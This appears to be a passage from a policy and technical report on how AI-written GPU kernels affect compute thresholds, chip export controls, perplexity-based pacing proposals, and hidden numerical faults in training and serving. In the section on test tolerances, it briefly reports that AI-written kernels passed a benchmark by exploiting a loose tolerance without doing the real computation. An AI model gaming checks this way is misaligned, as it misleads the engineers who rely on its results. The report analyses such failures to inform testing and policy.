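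In early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it might imminently meet the threshold for accelerated progress. In its amended S-1 filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. The statement is therefore partly a forecast, which the policy's wording allows.

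The policy's second condition is unclear about how Anthropic should count AI-written kernels. They increase the compute available for research, but automated research also produces them. At savings of around 1%, the choice of how to count them makes almost no difference. If AI-written code doubled experiment throughput, the resulting 24% rise in overall progress could determine whether a company close to the threshold had crossed it.

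## Do the gains let developers get around compute thresholds and chip controls?

Faster kernels don't help developers stay under a compute threshold, because the thresholds count arithmetic operations and faster code usually does the same operations in less time. Faster kernels can weaken rules that limit chips, chip-hours or spending, because developers can do more training within the same limit. Better algorithms are a bigger problem for compute thresholds, because they let developers train an equally capable model with fewer operations.

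### The thresholds in current law

Regulators based their thresholds on training FLOP when most progress came from larger training runs. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), such runs need scarce chips and energy, which governments can track, and their size roughly predicts how capable the model will be.

| Rule | Threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
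| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Revoked in January 2025 |

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model above its compute threshold has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, but the developer can argue against the classification. The European Commission can also put a model below the threshold in the same class because of its capabilities or impact. The EU's 2026 amendment to the AI Act postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems, as the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) explains. The amendment did not change the threshold, which is still 10²⁵ in the July 2026 consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*.

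California's law counts both integer and floating-point operations. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026. The final version covers the same models as California's law.

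President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. The state laws may also face a federal challenge. Mondaq's *New York enacts RAISE Act for AI transparency amid federal preemption debate* describes a December 2025 order in which Trump directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

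### Faster code and the FLOP count

Take a training run of just over 10²⁵ FLOP on 10,000 H100s. It lasts about 29 days at 40% utilisation. If better kernels raise utilisation to 60%, it lasts 19.5 days, but the chips still perform the same number of operations and the EU's presumption still applies. A threefold algorithmic improvement has a different effect:

| Version of the run | Utilisation | Days | Training FLOP | Over the EU threshold? |
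|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 29 | just over 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Faster kernels | 60% | 19.5 | just over 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Better algorithm | 40% | 9.8 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Both | 60% | 6.5 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No |

All four runs produce an equally capable model. Low-level code can even raise the FLOP count, since a developer who keeps the chips for the full 29 days at 60% utilisation gets about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP from them.

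Some fast kernels, however, change the number of operations. The model that sped up multiplication by a diagonal matrix skipped multiplications by zero, which lowers the count. FlashAttention raises the count during training because it repeats some calculations instead of storing their results. Neither effect is likely to matter much for a large run, since engineers have normally already removed obvious waste from its main operations.

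Moving to a smaller number format doesn't change the count either. An operation counts as one whether it uses 4-bit or 32-bit numbers, although a chip can do many more 4-bit operations per second. Integer operations count under California's wording, but the EU's text refers only to floating-point operations, so a developer who trained partly with integers might try to leave the integer operations out of the EU count.

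### How to count training compute

Developers have to estimate their own totals, and the European Commission (2025) has published guidelines on how to do it. They should generally include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 synthetic training examples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, unless the data is publicly accessible. Compute for safety testing doesn't count, and neither does compute that improves the model only through what people learn from it, such as exploratory work.

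That last exclusion covers much of the benefit of faster kernels. A company could use them to run twice as many experiments and find a better training method, and none of the experiments would add to the final model's total. The wording may also become outdated quickly, because it refers to lessons learnt by humans, while AI agents now run some experiments and act on the results themselves. It isn't clear whether a developer should count the compute used in those experiments.

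There are two common ways to estimate training compute. The first is to count 6 FLOP per token for each parameter used. By this rule, training a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token on 17 trillion tokens takes about 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP, however fast its kernels are.

The second method estimates compute from chip-hours using the training-time formula, so the result depends on the assumed utilisation. An outdated utilisation figure makes the estimate too low. If a developer trains on 10,000 H100s for 23 days at 60% utilisation, the true total is about 1.18 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the EU's threshold. An analyst who assumes the usual 40% gets 7.9 × 10²⁴, which is under it. The error is one third of the true total. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the Commission allows an error margin of 30%.

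The developer can avoid this mistake by measuring utilisation, but outsiders usually can't. A regulator who knows only how many chips a company used, and for how long, could assume 100% utilisation to be safe. On that assumption, 10,000 H100s could pass 10²⁵ FLOP in under 12 days, or in half that time with FP8, so the regulator would have to investigate many runs that were well below the threshold.

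For reinforcement learning, the estimate can instead be too high. This stage involves generating many answers, which is often memory-bound and runs at low utilisation. If the true utilisation were 5%, assuming 40% would make the estimate eight times too high. Using a separate figure for each stage would be more reliable than using one average for the whole project.

The best check is to compare the model size and amount of data a company declares with how long its chips ran. If they ran for much longer than the declared training should take, either utilisation was poor or the company ran something it didn't declare. This check becomes less precise as AI-written code makes utilisation harder to predict. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a 2025 report that Erben, Negele and colleagues wrote for the European Commission's research centre, discusses how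 to verify both declared and undeclared runs, and finds that standardised methods are needed. According to the European Parliament's briefing, as of October 2026 the Commission had not asked Europe's standards bodies for any standards on general-purpose models.

### Limits on money and machines

Some proposed laws have used training cost as well as the amount of compute, and developers can easily escape a cost test by writing better code. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. According to the California Assembly's bill analysis, *SB 1047*, developers would have calculated this cost using the average market price of cloud computing.

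At $2 per H100-hour, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million at 40% utilisation and about $94 million at 60%. A developer could therefore have left the bill's scope by improving its kernels while training the same model. The first version of New York's RAISE Act also had a $100 million cost test. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes how lawmakers replaced that test when they adopted California's definition.

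If a threshold counts only compute, cheaper training brings more developers into scope. Suppose a company has $15 million to spend at $3 per GPU-hour. At 40% utilisation it can afford 7.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and at 60% it can afford 1.07 × 10²⁵, enough to cross the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the European Commission estimated that a run of that size cost tens of millions of euros and noted that only a handful of companies made such models. Faster code is one of several reasons for that group to grow. In California, a newly covered company with annual revenue of $500 million or less would be exempt from the strictest requirements.

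The amount of training possible under a limit on cluster size depends on utilisation. The 2023 executive order required owners to report clusters with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 101,000 H100s at their BF16 peak. It didn't cap cluster size, but a future treaty or law could use the same measure to do so. A cluster at the limit would take 29 days to do 10²⁶ operations at 40% utilisation and 19 days at 60%. The increase would let its owner do 50% more training in a year without exceeding the limit.

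A regulator could correct for this by lowering the cap as typical utilisation rises. The correction would never have to be very large, since utilisation can't exceed 100%. The regulator could need a larger correction if it defined the cap in BF16 and developers moved to 4-bit training.

### Chip controls and kernels for other hardware

Export controls restrict which chips a country's developers can get. The US has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Under its October 2023 rules, a chip's score was its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, and the main limit was 4,800. An H100 scores about 15,800 (989 × 16). The US has changed its rules several times since. A kernel can't change a chip's peak speed, so it can't make a restricted chip legal to export, but it can get more work out of a permitted one.

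NVIDIA designed the H20 to stay within the 2023 export limits. Its BF16 peak is only 148 TFLOP/s, so even if better kernels raised its utilisation to 80%, it would do about 118 TFLOP/s of useful work in training, less than a third of what an H100 does at 40%. But its memory delivers 4 TB per second, compared with the H100's 3.35, and generating answers for users is usually limited by memory. An H20 with good kernels could therefore match or beat an H100 at that task. The US began to require licences for the H20 as well in April 2025.

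Better code therefore does little to close a large gap in arithmetic speed, and it helps both sides. If Chinese and American developers each double the useful work from their chips, the ratio between them stays the same. Chinese developers narrow the gap only if their code was worse to begin with, which is most likely on chips that have had less software work than NVIDIA's.

Huawei's Ascend chips matter most here because Chinese companies can buy them without an American licence. Ascend has its own programming tools, and models have been trained on far less published code for it than for NVIDIA's chips. Suppose an Ascend chip has 80% of an H100's peak speed but runs at 20% utilisation because its kernels are immature. It does 40% as much useful work as an H100 at 40% utilisation. If AI-written kernels doubled the Ascend chip's utilisation, it would do 80% as much, and a buyer would need 1.25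 Ascend chips to replace each H100 instead of 2.5.

The best evidence that agents could speed up kernels on Huawei's Ascend chips comes from AccelOpt's gains on Amazon's Trainium and Meta's gains on its own MTIA chip. Amazon and Meta control their hardware and can give their agents plenty of it to test on, as Huawei could. A reasonable guess is that agents would achieve similar gains on Ascend, but the size of the gain depends on how good its kernels already are, and engineers in China have been working on them by hand for years.

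The evidence on AMD's chips is mixed. Together AI's 3.7x claim for the MI355X is smaller than some gains from ordinary software updates on the same chip, so the early software left a lot of room for easy improvements. Wafer's faulty 104x kernel got through partly because AMD's software launched it instead of rejecting it. An agent depends on the chip maker's assembler, profiler and error messages, so poor tools can mislead it.

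AMD is an American company, and US export controls cover its most advanced chips too, so better kernels for AMD's chips mostly affect its competition with NVIDIA. Much of NVIDIA's software advantage comes from libraries such as cuBLAS, which have taken years of expert work to copy on another chip. Agents such as Meta's have greatly shortened that work, which makes switching easier. But NVIDIA is also using agents to improve its own kernels, and a customer who switches also needs networking, debugging tools and a cluster that rarely fails. AI-written code probably reduces NVIDIA's advantage fastest in serving, where a company can move one model at a time and go back if the results are poor.

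If China's developers do switch to domestic chips, American controls become somewhat less effective, but the supply of chips still limits how much computing China can do, because software can't increase the number that Huawei's suppliers make. A country with a fifth of the chips it wants could get the equivalent of two fifths by doubling utilisation, but could then gain little more by raising it further.

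Limits on remote access are meant to stop developers from renting restricted chips in foreign data centres. Faster kernels let a developer finish the same job in fewer rented hours, so to work as intended, a limit on rented computing would have to count the operations performed or assume high utilisation. Faster kernels don't help a developer get around a complete ban on renting, but such a ban gives developers a stronger reason to move their code to domestic chips, and AI agents make that move cheaper. Anyone with an internet connection can also download published kernels, even in countries where chip imports are restricted.

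### Lowering or adjusting the threshold

Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the 10²⁵ threshold when developments such as algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency make this necessary to keep up with the state of the art.

Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because a smaller run can then produce an equally capable model. But when training gets cheaper, more companies cross the threshold with models that are no longer exceptional. That is a reason to raise it, since the Commission's stated aim in 2024 was to single out the most advanced models.

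Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the danger regulators have in mind. It should rise with the largest training runs if they worry most about abilities that no model has had before, but fall as algorithms improve if they worry about a fixed ability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. The California Legislature recognised the second problem in *California SB 53* (2025), acknowledging that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that this may require another law.

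A threshold meant to catch a fixed ability would soon have to be very low. The table starts from 10²⁵ FLOP and uses three estimates of algorithmic progress from earlier in the report. The costs assume H100s at 40% utilisation and $3 an hour.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Threshold after two years | Cost of reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6x | 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $8.2 million |
| 3x | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $2.3 million |
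| 10x | 10²³ FLOP | $0.2 million |

In the last row, the law would cover a run that a university department could afford. Raising utilisation to 60% would cut each cost by a further third. The spread between the rows is also a problem, because a regulator would have to choose a rate that researchers can't agree on to within a factor of six.

Reinforcement learning complicates the choice further. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out that training methods differ in how much capability they add per unit of compute, and that training a model to reason probably adds more than the earlier stages. Two models with the same total FLOP can therefore have quite different abilities. A single compute threshold can't account for this, no matter how often regulators update it.

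SB 1047 would have let a new state agency set the compute threshold from 2027. An agency can act faster than a legislature, but developers would have been less certain which rules applied to a training run that takes months to plan.

### Testing capabilities directly

Training efficiency doesn't affect tests of what the finished model can do. The AI Act already allows this approach, since a model also counts as posing systemic risk if technical tools and benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities. The Commission has had the power to run its own evaluations since August 2026.

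Good tests take time and people. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that outside evaluators are still developing their methods and may be inconsistent at first. Developers also can't test a model until it exists, whereas they can work out its training FLOP in advance.

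For that reason, a compute threshold works better as a trigger for testing than as a measure of danger. Regulators can use it to decide which models to look at first. The main problem is then that it can miss a capable model trained with little compute. The Commission can still designate such a model if it finds out about it. More scrutiny of models just below the threshold would help, especially if the developer reports an unusually good training method.

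### OpenAI's perplexity proposal and Anthropic's reply

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that developers should compare models by how well they have learned to do this and use the result to inform shared safety standards. This measure lies between training FLOP and a test of dangerous abilities.

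For each token in a text that the model hasn't seen, take the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. Then:

loss = the average of −ln(probability)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower values of both are better. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when they began to solve open mathematical problems. If those figures use natural logarithms, as the 0.69 above does, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

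Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to go past each one until they can better understand and monitor what their models do. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, notes that Pachocki doesn't say where the first limit should be. A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, supported the idea. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that their post also leaves open who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

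Developers can't use faster kernels or better pretraining algorithms to get around a perplexity limit, only to reach it sooner and at lower cost. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) prefers it to a limit on compute alone because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from "compute efficiency gains rather than absolute compute".

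The most serious weakness of a limit based on loss is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. On December 4, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's own loss curve and an assessment of the idea. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. In his figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that a third model, o3, also has roughly the same loss and scores 149.

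OpenAI's published curve supports Kaplan's argument. Mowshowitz observes that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly everything OpenAI released in that time, including its reasoning models.

Kaplan also worries that if an agreement capped only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he says may be the more dangerous path. Faster code would make that shift easier, because much of the work in reinforcement learning is generating answers, and AI-written code seems to have more room to improve generation than pretraining. Legal compute thresholds count reinforcement learning, so they would cover part of what a perplexity limit misses.

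Losses are also hard to compare between companies. OpenAI measures loss on internal code that it keeps out of training, and Anthropic uses its own codebase, so a loss of 0.8 at one company doesn't mean the same as 0.8 at the other. Models also divide text into tokens in different ways, which changes the average loss per token. A neutral organisation could solve the first problem by testing every model on the same secret text. Measuring loss per character instead of per token is one way to manage the second.

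Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, are more concerned about cheating. They imagine a model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z. Its loss and perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this immediately, but a developer could make a model look worse in subtler ways, such as by changing what it learns to predict. Auditors would need to inspect the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to see whether its score improves suspiciously fast.

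Like a pause on large training runs, the proposal could also create an overhang, in this case of unused pretraining methods and faster kernels that a company could use all at once if it broke the agreement. Larsen and colleagues would like the agreement to restrict research on pretraining algorithms too. They think the limit would be worthwhile even without that restriction, because it would delay more capable models and companies could relax it gradually. They want a reasonable third party to judge compliance.

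Kaplan's reply goes further than OpenAI's posts on this point. According to The Rupture Brief, he suggests outside evaluators who work inside the companies. These evaluators could see utilisation, training FLOP, loss and capability test results together. A company could still improve its kernels, but it would be hard to hide how it used the time saved.

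## What happens when a fast kernel is subtly wrong?

A subtly wrong kernel usually returns plausible numbers instead of crashing. The model that uses it gives worse answers or trains badly, sometimes for months before anyone finds the cause. Researchers have documented many such faults in widely used software. None of the damage in the published accounts is attributed to AI-written code, but AI systems check their own kernels with the same kind of test that missed these faults.

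### Why tests accept small differences

Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions, as NVIDIA explains in its guide to floating-point arithmetic. BF16, for example, can represent 256 and 258 but not 257. A kernel that computes 256 + 1 + 1 from left to right gets 256, because each addition rounds back to 256. If it adds the two 1s first, it gets 258. Kernels often add in FP32 to reduce this error, but FP32 has the same problem above about 16.8 million.

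Neither order is a mistake. A fast kernel splits a sum among many threads, so it rarely adds numbers in the same order as the reference code. *Numerical behavior of NVIDIA tensor cores* notes that NVIDIA's documentation did not even specify the order in which tensor cores add. Tests therefore accept any result that is close enough:

|new result − reference| ≤ absolute tolerance + relative tolerance × |reference|

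KernelBench sets both tolerances to 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers and 0.01 for 16-bit ones. A programming mistake can cause an error small enough to pass. *Racer* (Vu and Tan, 2026) describes such a mistake in the InstanceNorm kernel of FlagGems, a library of GPU kernels. InstanceNorm rescales data using its variance. The kernel stores 1/√(variance + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. To recover the variance, it should square and invert the stored number and then subtract ε, but it adds ε instead, so the result is too large by 2ε.

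Suppose ε is 0.00001 and the test uses KernelBench's 32-bit tolerance:

| True variance | Kernel's result | Error | Allowed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00002 | 0.00002 | 0.0002 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000021 | 0.00002 | 0.0001 |

Both results pass, although the second is 21 times the true value. If the model later used that variance to rescale new data, its output would be about 40% too small. Vu and Tan warn that such an error can build up over millions of training steps and make training fail, but they did not observe this.

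Wafer's faulty softmax kernel passed because an absolute tolerance is too loose for tiny values. KernelBench has the same weakness. In one softmax task, the largest correct output is about 0.000004, so a table of zeros passes. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) found two AI-written kernels that had exploited this tolerance without doing the required computation. Tightening the tolerance helps only up to a point, because a test that is too strict rejects correct kernels that add numbers in a different order.

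### The main kinds of fault

Vu and Tan examined 2,408 kernels from 41 open-source projects and found 82 bugs in 23 libraries. Of these, 76 were new, and maintainers or independent contributors have so far confirmed 41. The study doesn't separate AI-written kernels from human-written ones, so it can't show which are more reliable.

| Why an ordinary test can miss the bug | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
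| Only a rare input value triggers it | 7 | A function mishandles values exactly at its threshold |
| The result depends on old memory contents or on settings the test never varied | 11 | A sum starts from whatever the memory held before |
| The kernel also writes outside its output | 6 | A kernel writes 4,096 results into space for 64 |
| The error is smaller than the tolerance | 6 | InstanceNorm adds ε instead of subtracting it |
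| Threads interfere with each other | 4 | The result depends on timing |
| The kernel reads outside its input | 7 | A kernel fetches numbers past the end of a table |
| Tests skip the faulty path, repeat its mistake or compare nothing | 40 | A kernel that encodes word positions pairs the wrong numbers |
| Other | 1 | A kernel changes unused padding |

By Vu and Tan's assessment, even a tester that could try every possible input value would find only 47 of the 82.

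A kernel can be correct for some array sizes and wrong for others. Kernels process data in blocks, and the last block is often only partly full. Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, deliberately added a typical mistake in handling that block to a softmax kernel. Suppose a row holds three scores, all zero, and the kernel reads four at a time. Softmax should turn each score into one third. A correct kernel fills the empty fourth place with minus infinity, which adds nothing to the total. The faulty one fills it with zero, which counts as a fourth score, so each real score becomes one quarter. With 256 scores, no place is empty and the faulty kernel gives the correct answer.

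The faulty softmax passed all ten of Sarkar's tests that used only ordinary sizes but failed six of the ten that used awkward sizes. Sarkar planted the mistakes, so the experiment shows what a test can miss but not how often AI models make such mistakes.

A kernel has a race when its threads use the same memory without coordinating, so that the result can depend on which thread gets there first. Such a kernel can pass many tests and then fail when the timing changes. *LARK* (2026) reports a race in a softmax kernel that shipped with llm.c, an open-source program for training language models. The kernel discards the affected value, so its output is still correct and comparing outputs would not reveal the race. If someone later edited the code to use that value, the race could make the output wrong.

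A compiler can introduce a race into a kernel whose source code is correct. According to the release notes for Triton 3.7.1, the previous version sometimes left out an instruction that makes a copy wait for its data. The copy could then read the memory too early and produce wrong results.

One kernel that Vu and Tan studied adds partial sums into a memory cell without first setting the cell to zero. If the true sum is 100 and the cell still holds 5 from earlier work, the result is 105. New memory often happens to contain zeros during tests, which hides the mistake. Reading outside an array can be just as hard to notice. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (2025) describes out-of-bounds reads that return zeros on current GPUs, so the tests pass, but future chips may not behave the same way.

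A kernel can calculate in a smaller number format and convert the result back, as many of the rejected SOL-ExecBench submissions did. The output's format doesn't show this. Rounding to BF16 changes a number by up to about 0.4%. Under KernelBench's 32-bit tolerance, a result rounded this way always passes if the correct value is below about 0.026. Most values produced by softmax over a long row are that small.

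A softmax kernel can overflow in FP16, where the largest number is about 65,500. Softmax raises e to the power of each score, and e¹² is about 163,000. Kernels normally avoid the problem by subtracting the largest score first. An FP16 kernel that skipped this step would work on small scores but produce infinity at a score of 12. KernelBench's inputs lie between 0 and 1, so they would never trigger the error. BF16 has a much wider range, so the same mistake would cause overflow only at scores of about 89 or more.

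### Claude's degraded answers in 2025

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse or inconsistent answers. Anthropic traced the complaints to three separate faults, one of them in a compiler. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the company's postmortem.

The compiler fault affected how the server chose the next token. Before choosing, a server can narrow the options to the k most likely tokens, a step called top-k. Anthropic used an approximate version of this step on Google's TPU chips. XLA, the compiler for those chips, had a latent bug that made it compile the approximate version incorrectly.

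A fault in the sampling step can spoil an answer even if the rest of the model works perfectly. Suppose the three most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.05, and a faulty top-k step drops the first. If the server chooses between the other two in proportion to their probabilities, it picks the token with a 10% probability about 67% of the time. Every later token also depends on that choice.

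The compiler bug affected requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. A routing error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour, and a misconfiguration of TPU servers corrupted some output from Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. The three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware, which made them hard to separate. On September 12, Anthropic announced in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes, and it declared the incident resolved on September 17.

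InfoQ's account doesn't attribute any of these faults to AI-written code. The incident is still relevant because the compiler fault occurred despite Anthropic's strict standards for making its models behave equivalently on Amazon, NVIDIA and Google chips. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and better tools for investigating users' complaints.

Open-source servers have similar problems. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected 929 bugs from five such programs. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined silent errors, in which vLLM or SGLang returns a poor answer without reporting a problem. Of the 70 resolved cases it studied, kernels caused 24.5% and numerical precision another 19.4%. The rest came from other parts of the server or from mistakes in how it implemented a model.

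One of these errors cut Gemma 3's score on Hellaswag, a test of common-sense reasoning, by nearly 30%. When asked to total a food order, the Google model answered $29 in the reference software and $100 in vLLM. Developers spent months on wrong explanations before they found that vLLM was misusing a form of attention that looks only at nearby tokens. The attention kernel wasn't at fault, so testing it alone would have missed the problem.

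### OpenAI's change to Triton

Triton used to replace a multiplication followed by an addition with a fused multiply-add, or FMA. GNU's *Fused Multiply-Add* explains that an FMA calculates the exact product, adds the third number and rounds only once. Separate instructions round twice.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. The exact product is 5.6088. With separate steps, the product rounds to 5.61 and the answer is 0.01. An FMA rounds only once, at the end, and gives 0.0088, so the extra rounding makes the first answer 14% too large. Moments in Graphics gives a more extreme example in 32-bit arithmetic, which it calls contrived. Separate steps give 8, while an FMA gives the correct value, 6.365860462.

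In 2026, OpenAI removed this automatic replacement. Barber reports that Neil Dhar of OpenAI described in a conference talk how the company used Codex, its coding agent, for large-scale changes that strip hidden rules out of Triton. OpenAI put explicit FMA calls into the kernels that had relied on the old behaviour. According to Barber, this may have fixed all of OpenAI's own kernels, but not everyone else's. When Dhar revealed that the change was already in the public version, there were "a few hurried code searches".

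Barber doesn't report any failure caused by the change. For most kernels, one extra rounding probably makes no practical difference. A good argument for the change is that kernel authors can now see and control where the rounding happens. The risk is that people who upgrade Triton without knowing about the change can get different results from the same source code, and they may see no reason to repeat their tests.

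Automatic FMAs can cause errors too. In *FMAs (and softmax (and floating point)) considered harmful*, PyTorch developers discuss what happens when a program calculates the same value twice and gets slightly different answers. A compiler may make a program recalculate a value because that can be faster than fetching it from memory.

Inconsistent rounding can cause a serious error in softmax. When the kernel subtracts the largest score from itself, the result should be exactly 0, and e⁰ is 1. But if that score is about 100 million, neighbouring FP32 numbers are 8 apart, so rounding can change the score by up to 4. If the kernel rounds one copy of the score and an FMA uses the other unrounded, the difference could be 4 instead of 0, and e⁴ is about 55. Scores this large are unusual, but a test with ordinary inputs would not reveal the problem.

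### Correct rounding that made training fail

A kernel can damage a training run without containing a programming mistake. For more than two years, people training GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with FlashAttention in BF16 reported that the loss sometimes shot up after several thousand steps and training collapsed. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (Qiu and Yao, 2025) explains the cause of these failures.

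Researchers recorded the training data from a failed run and replayed it in the same order, changing one part of the calculation at a time. Training still collapsed with tiling turned off. Replacing FlashAttention with standard attention in just the second of the model's twelve layers prevented the collapse. So did using FP32 for just one matrix product, the attention weights multiplied by the matrix V.

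The error arose when several scores in the same row tied for the largest. Before the final division, their attention weights were then all exactly 1, so the kernel added entries of V without shrinking them. In the affected columns, most of these entries were negative. Adding two of them often gave a sum that needed one more binary digit than BF16 allows, and rounding these particular sums tended to make them more negative.

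In one addition, the exact sum was −4.70399 and BF16 rounded it to −4.71875, an error of about 0.015. The rounding was correct, because −4.71875 is the nearest number BF16 can represent. KernelBench's 16-bit tolerance would allow an error of 0.057 here, almost four times as large.

Training normally survives rounding because errors in opposite directions cancel out. These errors mostly pointed the same way, and so did their effect on the model's weights, so over many steps some weights grew steadily until training collapsed. FlashAttention normally subtracts the largest score in a row from every score. When scores tied for the largest, Qiu and Yao made it subtract a larger number, such as twice the largest score, so that no attention weight was exactly 1. The change makes no difference in exact arithmetic. With it, the small GPT-2 model trained for 600,000 steps without collapsing.

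The fault appeared on both NVIDIA and Huawei chips, so it wasn't specific to one manufacturer. But Qiu and Yao analysed only one kind of failure in GPT-2 models, and they caution that larger models and 8-bit formats need separate study.

### When training and serving code disagree

Reinforcement learning for language models usually uses a fast serving engine to generate answers and a separate training engine to adjust the weights based on those answers. The engines have different kernels, so they give slightly different probabilities even with identical weights. Each adjustment is slightly wrong because it is calculated as if the answers came from the training engine's probabilities.

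Small differences add up over a long answer. *Relax* (2026) measured the average gap between the engines' log-probabilities for each token and found 0.0122 in BF16 and 0.0016 in FP16, which keeps three more bits of precision. If gaps of 0.0122 were randomly positive or negative, they would add up to roughly 0.4 over 1,000 tokens, and the engines' probabilities for the whole answer would differ by a factor of about 1.5. If the gaps all had the same sign, the factor would be about 200,000.

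Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, tested how much the mismatch between training and inference matters. They chose 1,460 mathematics problems that a small model already solved between 20% and 80% of the time, so a sound training method should have brought its accuracy close to 100%. With a standard method in BF16, accuracy peaked at 73% in one software framework and 84% in another, then collapsed. Using FP16 for both training and generation raised accuracy to about 99%. Training in BF16 but generating in FP32 also prevented the collapse, but made generation almost three times slower.

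The damage isn't always so severe. In the *Relax* experiment, BF16 learned more slowly at first, but its final reward was within 0.03 of FP16's.

A mismatch can also arise when software copies the weights from one engine to the other. The training engine keeps them in FP32, and the serving engine often gets a copy rounded to BF16. Near 0.02, BF16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so rounding hides any change smaller than 0.00006. If each training step moves a weight by 0.000001, the served copy changes only after about 60 steps in the same direction.

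Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, measured this in a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Only 0.4–0.5% of the served weights changed at each step, and the served model lagged 50 to 150 steps behind the training engine. The usual check missed the lag because it compared two calculations that both used the rounded weights. Their remedy rounds each weight up or down at random, with odds that make the average correct, and trains on the same rounded copy that the server uses. Across 25 matched pairs of runs, those with the remedy scored an average of 6.1 percentage points higher.

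### From wrong numbers to safety risks

Developers test a model for dangerous behaviour before release, and the results are useful only if users get the same model. Gao and Gao found that the saved FP32 weights could score 12 to 50 points below the BF16 copy that was serving answers. A developer who tested the saved weights could therefore underestimate what the served model can do. Their experiments used small models and measured skills such as logic and mathematics rather than dangerous abilities.

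Ordinary rounding differences seem much less worrying than real faults. Qi and colleagues ran a finished model in BF16, FP16 and FP32, and it scored 29.9%, 30.9% and 28.4% on a mathematics competition. Higher precision gave no consistent advantage across their tests. A real fault is particularly dangerous if it depends on array size. For example, a fault that appeared only in very long conversations could make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests in them, and safety tests with short prompts would miss it. The incidents at Anthropic and in vLLM show that users can get a worse model than the one its developers tested, but the accounts describe poorer answers, not a loss of safety training.

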